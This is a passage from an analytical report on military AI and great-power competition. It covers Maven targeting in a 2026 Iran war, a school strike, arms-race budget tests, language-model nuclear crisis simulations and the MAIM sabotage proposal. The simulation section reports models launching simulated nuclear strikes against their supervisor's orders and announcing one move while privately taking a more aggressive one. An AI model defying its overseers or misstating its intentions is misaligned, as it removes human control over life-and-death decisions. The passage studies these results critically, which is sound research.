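Supporters of speed can point to the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It struck 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to White House figures cited in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

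Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version used 179 data sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, which an analyst can confirm or reject. The system then suggests which aircraft or missile could strike a target, accounting for distance, time and fuel, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. A language model such as Claude lets staff ask questions in ordinary English and helps them look for patterns. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose the weapons.

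The best evidence that Maven saves labour comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's best targeting team with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

It is much harder to say how many of the strikes on Iran depended on AI. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. The number of targets hit also depends on the missiles and aircraft available, the enemy's defenses and how many sites planners had listed before the war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it was unclear exactly how the American military was using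 AI in Iran. A count of targets also doesn't show whether the strikes achieved what the government wanted.

#### The school in Minab

The worst known error came on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon inquiry who blamed a series of failures, including outdated intelligence, the rush to approve targets, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

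The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which builds Maven, has said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting problems in it.

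Accounts differ on AI's part in the error. In March Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by then. These accounts can all be true, since people can fail to update a record, software can suggest a target from it, and another person can approve that target. Human approval offers little protection if the approver assumes that the software has already checked the facts.

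Faster strikes also multiply the effect of existing errors. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong. At 34 strikes a day, an army hits a wrong target about once every three days. At 340 a day, it hits three or four every day. To strike ten times faster without hitting more wrong targets, it would have to cut the database's error rate to 0.1 percent.

In Minab the harm fell on Iranian civilians. The danger would be more widely shared in a war between nuclear powers, where an outdated record could lead one side to hit the other's nuclear forces by mistake.

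#### From Iran to China

Success against Iran is weak evidence of how Maven would perform in a war with China. Maven depends on sensors and the networks that carry their data, and under its doctrine the PLA would attack these first. China can probably do far more than Iran to blind satellites, jam communications and plant false information. If Maven received data from only a few of its sources, staff who had grown used to it might perform worse than staff who had never used it.

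AI could, however, matter more in a war with China than it did in Iran, because there would be many more ships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers than human analysts could follow. The United States would still need enough weapons. A country with 4,000 long-range missiles that fires one at each target can strike 100 targets a day for 40 days, or 1,000 a day for four. After the Iran war, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in Tomahawk production. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that American operations in 2026 exposed "the insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". Faster targeting can't make up for that shortage, though nobody has shown that AI caused it.

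China also learned from the war without fighting in it. Its military writers could study American methods, much as Russia and Ukraine studied each other's drones, but the Chinese writers had only public reports.

### Rerunning Scharre's test

Scharre's 2021 test compares growth in total military spending with Wallace's threshold of 10 percent a year after inflation. He put AI's share of the American defence budget at about 0.7 percent in 2021 and at roughly 1 percent in a later interview with Rodriguez.

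The latest American request totals $1,450 billion, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Of this, $1,100 billion would come from the ordinary annual budget and $350 billion from reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk puts the increase at $445 billion, or 44 percent, which implies a total of about $1,005 billion the year before.

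Congress seems unlikely to approve all of it. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has proposed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation and that the Senate has stalled. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expects a final total nearer $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. The table assumes inflation of 3 percent.

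| What Congress approves | Total | Growth after inflation | Above 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full request | $1,450 billion | 40% | Yes |
| The ordinary budget plus the House's $60 billion | $1,160 billion | 12% | Yes |
| The ordinary budget only | $1,100 billion | 6% | No |
| Coons's estimate | About $1,000 billion | −3% | No |

China appears to fall below the threshold. Beijing announced a 7.2 percent increase in its military budget for each year from 2023 to 2025, and Chinese prices barely rose in that period. Many outsiders think China spends more than it admits, but a higher total doesn't by itself mean faster growth. Some researchers told the New York Times that China's spending on military AI was comparable to America's, but that doesn't show how fast it is growing either. Wallace's definition requires simultaneous abnormal growth on both sides, so Scharre's conclusion still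 holds on these figures, though less securely than in 2021.

The requested share for AI has grown too. MeriTalk counts $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the services' command systems. Adding the $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group brings this to $113 billion, or about 8 percent of the total request. That count is generous, since ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of the drone money and finds only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Much of the rest is for buying drones, shooting them down and supplying troops under attack.

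Nearly 90 percent of the $113 billion also depends on reconciliation. Without that money, about $13.5 billion would remain, or 1.2 percent of a $1.1 trillion budget, close to Scharre's figure. The Senate's own bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

The test could miss an arms race in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress rejects the extra money, the Pentagon may give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones. The United States could then race hard in AI while its total budget hardly changed. The test could also suggest a race where there is none. Hegseth calls the drone money a one-time investment, and a single large increase isn't the same as a spiral in which each side keeps responding to the other.

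In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre warned that believing in a race could lead armed forces to cut testing, so he advised governments to stop talking about an "AI arms race", a phrase Hegseth's memo uses. Scharre also cited a 2019 RAND Corporation study that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

Scharre argued that military bureaucracy does not always prevent reckless haste, citing the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to go from first idea to first deployment yet went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents, which caused almost a third of American service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. They may therefore accept unreliable software that a civilian company would hold back.

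### Who can reorganise faster

Horowitz doubts that "arms race" is the right idea. He compares AI with electricity, computers and the aeroplane, and notes that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. He has long argued that a new technology gives the most lasting advantage to the armed forces that reorganise around it, whoever invented it, by changing how units train, who makes decisions, which jobs exist and which old weapons they keep. The harder these changes are, the longer a successful first mover stays ahead, because a rival can buy or steal the technology without being able to use it well.

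Getting the technology first matters less than it seems, because a country must also reorganise to use it. Suppose the United States gets a new kind of AI a year before China but needs three years to reorganise around it, while China needs two. Both countries would have a working capability at the same time, and China may have avoided some American mistakes. If the United States could reorganise in one year, it would be two years ahead.

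History offers some support for lasting advantages of this kind. Scharre points out that Europe, China and India each held between a quarter and a third of world manufacturing in 1790. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Countries that industrialised early gained power over those that did not and kept their lead for generations. A better army alone would not have produced that lead, which came from whole economies. If AI works the same way, civilian adoption could matter more than any weapon.

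American performance so far is mixed. CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users in 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025. But the project began in 2017, and the Pentagon only ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget line in March 2026. Replicator lasted about two years. A separate programme aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, which is less than Ukraine makes in a month at its 2025 rate. Minab was partly a failure to reorganise, because the military had connected fast new software to a database that people still updated by hand. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a serious attempt to deal with such problems, though a new headquarters could add bureaucracy instead of removing it.

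China has its own obstacles. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three defence specialists from its list of members, which Morris and colleagues describe as part of a widening purge. Two days later the chief designer of the J-20 fighter was no longer listed on another academy's website. A court gave the former chairman of China's main military aircraft company a suspended death sentence for corruption. Engineers who have seen this may be reluctant to report that a prestigious AI project doesn't work.

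Beijing also wants commercial companies to contribute new ideas, but CSET found that 11 of the 15 organisations that won the most AI contracts from the PLA were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The PLA also hopes AI will compensate for weak officers. Good software could let it skip years of training, but officers who can't judge a situation on their own are less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

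It isn't clear which country is adapting faster. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) thought it was hard to tell where either military stood, and neither has used AI against an equal since then. Analysts can count aircraft in satellite images, but they can't see from those images whether officers have changed how they work.

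## Crisis simulations: how machine speed and AI advice affect escalation

Nobody knows how two nuclear powers with military AI would behave in a crisis, so researchers have studied this with wargames and simulations. They worry mainly that automated weapons on opposing sides will react to each other faster than people can intervene, and that AI advisers will push leaders towards force. The second risk could arise even if only one side uses AI advisers.

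### How an accidental war could start

Suppose two states patrol a disputed border with drones that return fire automatically. State A programs its drones to reply to any attack with 0.9 times the force they received. State B sets its drones to 1.3 times, because its officers think a firm reply deters. A sensor error then makes one of A's drones fire. B's drones reply with 1.3 times the force of the first shot, and A's then reply with 1.17 times the force of that shot. Each further round of replies multiplies the force by 1.17, so after 30 rounds it has grown more than a hundredfold. At one second per round, that takes half a minute, which is probably too short for a duty officer to work out what happened.

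The escalation in this example comes from how the two programs respond to each other, not from their speed. If B had also chosen 0.9, each round trip would have shrunk the force to 0.81 of its previous level, and the fight would have died out however fast the drones were. Speed matters because it leaves people no time to interrupt a growing fight. State A could have tested its drones against copies of themselves thousands of times without finding the problem, because it depends on B's program, which A can't see.

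States may automate anyway because they fear being slower than a rival. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre recalls that Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets had an accident of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The two American market regulators traced the crash partly to an investment fund whose software was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The software aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

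High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and sold them on to each other. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's software sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Each program was following its instructions, and the crash came from the way they interacted. (The exchange disputed how much the fund's order mattered.)

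The exchange's own software then stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. Selling eased and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares that had been made at prices far from the shares' earlier values.

War has no equivalent of halting trading or cancelling trades. Every trader accepts the exchange's authority to stop trading, but two hostile states would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would suspect the other of using it to reload. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after it lands. Traders also share an interest in a working market, while a state that is winning a fast exchange of fire may not want it to stop.

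In another respect, the analogy exaggerates the danger. A sell order reaches the market in milliseconds, but drones and missiles can take minutes or hours to arrive, and armies run out of them. A "flash war" is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, where nothing physical has to travel, or where defences already have to fire automatically, as on a warship under missile attack. Scharre thinks fighting at machine speed will take several decades to spread along a whole front. But even a small automated clash could kill soldiers and leave the two governments without any idea who started it.

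### A wargame with autonomous forces

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a RAND wargame to study how AI and autonomous weapons affect escalation. Human players represented states with these systems in a future confrontation in East Asia. They signaled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their machines. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game.

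The players were committing themselves visibly, which the game of Chicken rewards. An experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggests this might work because automated nuclear threats reduce human control, which may make them more credible. Reduced human control also makes an accident harder to stop.

RAND's result is suggestive at best. It comes from a single game in which people had to imagine how future machines would behave, so it can't show how likely such an escalation is. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios and checking each new system for its potential to escalate a conflict.

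### Language models in charge of nations

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated two weeks of interaction among eight invented nations. In each run, the same model made the decisions for all eight. It could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences.

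*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict. Some models also began arms races. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

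Fujimoto and Benz describe similar results from Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Models that reasoned better were not safer, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced these models too.

Results like these are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with their instructions. They behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The crisis included no nuclear options, so the study did not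 compare experts and models on nuclear use.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Its options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's choice first.

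| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Deliberate choices of all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | One |

GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between games with and without a deadline. It was restrained when there was no deadline and lost every such game against another model. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won most of those games. This fits the theory that a known last round undermines restraint. But Payne used different crises for the games with deadlines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

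Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a threat or use of nuclear weapons, and only 18 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive moves went further than it had said they would. Payne told Axios he was surprised by how easily the models learned to say one thing and do another (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

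The outcome also depended on which models played each other. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear threats. When Claude played itself, it used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended in the seventh. Testing a model against one opponent therefore provides little evidence of how it would behave against another, a problem A also had with its border drones.

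#### What the 95 percent figure means

News reports focused on the finding that 95 percent of the games included tactical nuclear use. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its moves. Both figures can be right because an average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 percent of games would include at least one.

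The critique also objects to how Payne simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more aggressive than the model had chosen, and accidents never made a move milder. There were 46 accidents. Two of them caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and in both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, as is realistic in a crisis. But those two accidents ended their games immediately, so neither side could explain or hold back.

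The scoring also rewarded aggression, because the side that acted more forcefully each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. A model that made a concession would normally lose territory, so the lack of concessions may reflect the rules as much as the models. A real government might also gain something by backing down, such as avoiding a war its citizens don't want.

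### One model, very different advice

Armed forces are more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it run a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

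Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would not know from one answer that asking again could produce the opposite advice, and could keep asking to get a particular answer.

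The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference may not reflect bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. They had no human answers for comparison, and the models could not ask for more information or consult an ally.

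Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language can also affect a model's advice. The models he tested advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the state was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a strike in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 runs in Japanese. With the question in English, the figure rose to 93 percent when Touchent told the model to write out its reasoning in English, and was 37 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language.

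GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these recent studies, which makes it possible to see how much the setting matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single question with five options | In under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis against another model | In 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis against another model | In every game |
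| Touchent, in English | Told to win against an opponent that can't retaliate | In every run |

These rates are not directly comparable, because a game involves many decisions and a question involves only one. But they differ so much that no single test can establish that a model is safe to consult in a crisis. Whoever approves a model for military use would have to test it with the instructions, documents and languages its users will have, and repeat the tests whenever the model is replaced. The Pentagon now wants to replace models within 30 days of a new one's release. By October 2026, the makers of the models in these three studies had already released newer ones.

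### Whether people would overrule the machine

Requiring human approval protects against bad AI advice only if the person can disagree with that advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some of them received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

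The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more sceptical, or they might defer more when they are tired and short of time. The result still suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make staff less careful, which matters for a department that plans to give commercial AI models to three million people.

In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov usefully disagreed with his warning system, which reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, so he did not report an attack, and he was right. An AI system might not have reached the same conclusion. As Scharre told Rodriguez, developers have no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, and AI often does badly in situations unlike those in its training data.

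An officer can't simply trust an alarm, even from a good warning system. Suppose the system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000, only about 1 alarm in 100 will be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 100, about 91 in 100 will be real. The officer needs to know which of these situations they are in, and can't learn that from the system's accuracy.

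### What simulations can and can't show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that wargames are a way to study human judgement, and that when models play each other, we learn about models and very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because a model trained on public texts learns mainly the threats. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

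This objection is a strong reason not to use such games to predict what presidents would do, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a bias in the training texts would still affect the advice a model gives a president's staff. However, the simulations put models fully in charge, and no state is known to let a language model decide on the use of force. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions. A realistic test would have human teams on both sides, some with AI advisers and some without, and would measure whether the advice changed what they did.

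None of the experiments with language models tests speed either, because the games wait until both sides have chosen. They provide evidence about judgement, though people often cite them as evidence of a coming flash war. The case for a flash war still rests on reasoning, the example of financial markets and RAND's single wargame.

### How AI could calm a crisis

AI could also make war less likely by making surprise attacks harder. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States tracked the build-up with satellite images and other intelligence, then declassified some of it to convince its European allies of the threat. Scharre thinks AI could make such preparations easier to see. Each side has less reason to strike first if it can tell that the other is not about to attack.

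Better software could also reduce false alarms. In the example above, cutting them from one day in 1,000 to one day in 10,000 would raise the share of real alarms in quiet times from 1 percent to 9 percent. But ten alarms in eleven would still be false, so someone would still have to question each one.

Good warning also depends on reliable data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB officers filled the system with worthless reports because their superiors judged them by how much information they sent. An AI system with the same inputs would process them faster, and its estimates might sound more certain.

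AI could also give leaders more time to think. An army could use the hours that software such as Maven saves to check each target or consider how the enemy will interpret a move. Panda and Reddie favour a similar role in wargames, where models could help human players anticipate an adversary's responses. The American campaign in Iran suggests that an army at war will use much of the saved time to strike more targets, but leaders in a crisis would have more reason to slow down before war begins.

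The LessWrong critique goes further and suggests treaties that would let an AI system veto an escalation ordered by people but never start one. This would guard against a reckless leader, but it could also weaken deterrence, because a rival would have less to fear from attacking if it thought the system might block retaliation. Governments have always faced this problem with nuclear forces, since they want their weapons to work every time they give a valid order and never at any other time.

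### Which dangers need two sides

Unstable advice and over-trusting staff are dangers even if the rival has no AI. In the payoff table, they add to *h*, the expected harm from each racing programme. A state can reduce both dangers on its own by asking a model the same question many times and training officers to disagree with it. This also benefits the rival, which would be the target of a mistaken attack.

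Both sides must automate their replies for the exchange of fire between border drones to grow, or for escalation to depend on which two models face each other. Both dangers are part of *k*, the extra loss when two automated forces interact. Neither state can measure *k* alone because each keeps its software secret. Joint tests could reveal some of it, but a state would have to show its rival how its weapons respond to an attack, which an attacker would want to know. Until someone finds a way around that, estimates of *k* will be mostly guesswork.

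## Deterrence by sabotage: the proposal to stop any state from winning outright

In the missile race and the drone war, each lead ended when the rival caught up. If AI becomes able to do AI research, a lead might last, because the first country with such a system could improve it so quickly that no rival ever catches up. That country would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals. Some people conclude that their own country must build such a system first, while others propose to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any country that gets close to building one.

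### How a lead of months could become permanent

People still direct AI research, though AI systems do a growing share of the work. If the systems no longer needed people, each generation of AI would design the next, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. According to the argument for a decisive advantage, the first country to reach that point could run huge numbers of AI researchers at machine speed. These AI researchers could also design weapons, and might find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. The country could then use those weapons to stop the rival from finishing its own system, making its lead permanent.

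Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and its research speeds up tenfold once AI takes over. When the rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in 40 months. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. If research only doubled in speed, the gap would be eight months of progress at the old pace, which a rival could probably tolerate.

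Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of two leading AI companies who take the idea seriously. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. Their companies attract investors partly on such hopes, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government can base its security on the companies being wrong.

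Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China would lose little if the United States built superintelligence a week before China did, and that China would be in danger only if the gap in capability became large and stayed large.

### How long leads in AI have lasted

The best evidence comes from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their owners' computers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its previous estimate was three months, and its later studies of particular skills found longer lags.

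| What Epoch measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Comparing open models with closed ones roughly compares China with the United States, because Chinese companies make the strongest open models in Epoch's data and American companies make the strongest closed ones. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153.

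Four months may be too short an estimate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap seems to be almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It also noted that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, reports a range of three to seven months since early 2025 and criticizes the tests for using simpler software than people use in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* names the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cyber skills, which matter most to armed forces.

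A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. None of it tests the recursion argument directly, because people directed the research on both sides throughout. The figures also mostly cover publicly released models, and a country that had automated its research would have good reason to keep its best system secret. The lag is still a rough guide to how far apart the two countries might be when a recursion began. A seven-month lead and a tenfold speed-up would produce a gap of almost six years' worth of progress.

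Whether such a speed-up is coming is still disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that its early stages can arguably be seen in how much AI engineers now rely on coding agents. But an engineer who works faster with an agent still chooses what to work on. Automated researchers would also need chips and electricity for their experiments, which is one reason Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up.

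#### From models to armed forces

A country whose AI models are only slightly behind a rival's may still be far behind militarily. Delaney notes that China might fall behind even if it had the same models as the United States, because it has less compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that run them. A country that stole a rival's AI weapons designer but had a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies of it.

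New weapons also take time to build and deploy. An AI might design a missile defence in a week, but a country still has to build the interceptors, test them and train crews. If that takes three years, a rival that steals the design after seven months could field the same defence seven months after the leader, or many years later if its factories are worse. The leader has no new protection during those three years, so its rival has time to respond. Cyberweapons are the main exception, because a country can use them almost as soon as it has the code and a way into the target.

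### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set out the plan for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Other states would want to stop the project in either case, and for now they probably could.

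Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state watches the others' AI projects and threatens to disable any that looks like a bid for dominance. Each knows the others would do the same to it, so if the threats work, no state makes such a bid.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it needs weapons that can survive the attack and a way to identify the attacker. Under MAIM, a state acts before the danger arrives, and Hendrycks and Khoja say it therefore needs neither. They compare the idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and Iran were at war five months after the essay appeared.

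#### The escalation ladder

States would start with small, deniable attacks and escalate only if the project continued. Delaney lists possible steps, which go further than those in *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how well some of them would work. The table draws on Delaney and *Refining MAIM*.

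| Step | Intended effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hack a training run | Corrupt or delay the new model | Developers can return to an earlier saved copy |
| Spread malware that wrecks hardware | Destroy chips | Operators can switch off the power before it reaches most of them |
| Cut cables or grid connections in secret | Shut a data centre | Owners can repair the damage |
| Fire missiles at data centres and power stations | Destroy the project's hardware | The victim may retaliate |
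| Explode a nuclear weapon high above the country | Burn out electronics and set AI back by years | This is a nuclear attack |

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down. It also shows that the threat is serious, which matters because governments often bluff. Delaney mentions China's history of "final warnings" that came to little.

Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss the ladder in advance, say which activities would trigger it and gradually replace spying with inspections. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout. Delaney writes that supporters of MAIM might have to recommend that countries build data centres away from military bases and essential services, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign spies could see in.

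Few defence ministries would like this advice, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences and left themselves open to each other's missiles. The AI version carries an added risk, because weak security also lets criminals and smaller states steal the models.

#### How reliable the threat has to be

Suppose a state gets 3 if everyone holds back, as in the payoff table, and *W* if it makes a successful bid for dominance. If sabotage stops the bid, it gets 1. When sabotage works with probability *q*, the state does at least as well by holding back if

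*W*(1 − *q*) + *q* ≤ 3, or *q* ≥ (*W* − 3)/(*W* − 1).

If winning is worth 5, sabotage has to work half the time to deter a bid. That rises to about 90 percent if winning is worth 20, and about 98 percent if it is worth 100. Sabotage that usually works would therefore deter a bid for a better drone, but might not deter one for permanent supremacy.

Abecassis makes the same objection without the algebra. He thinks sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it, and that delay is a weak threat against a government that expects to rule or be ruled. The obvious remedy is to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. If a failed bid brought a war worth −50 to the state that made it, a 24 percent chance of failure would be enough to deter a bid for a prize of 20. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of a war that would be terrible for both sides.

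Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. In the formula, if holding back is worth only 1, no value of *q* below certainty deters anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can limit the threat of sabotage to fully automated AI research. A state that leaves people in charge of its research would then keep its AI industry, which is worth much more than a wrecked data centre. They add that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. This is a good reply if outsiders can tell fully automated research from research that people direct.

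### Can saboteurs reach the project?

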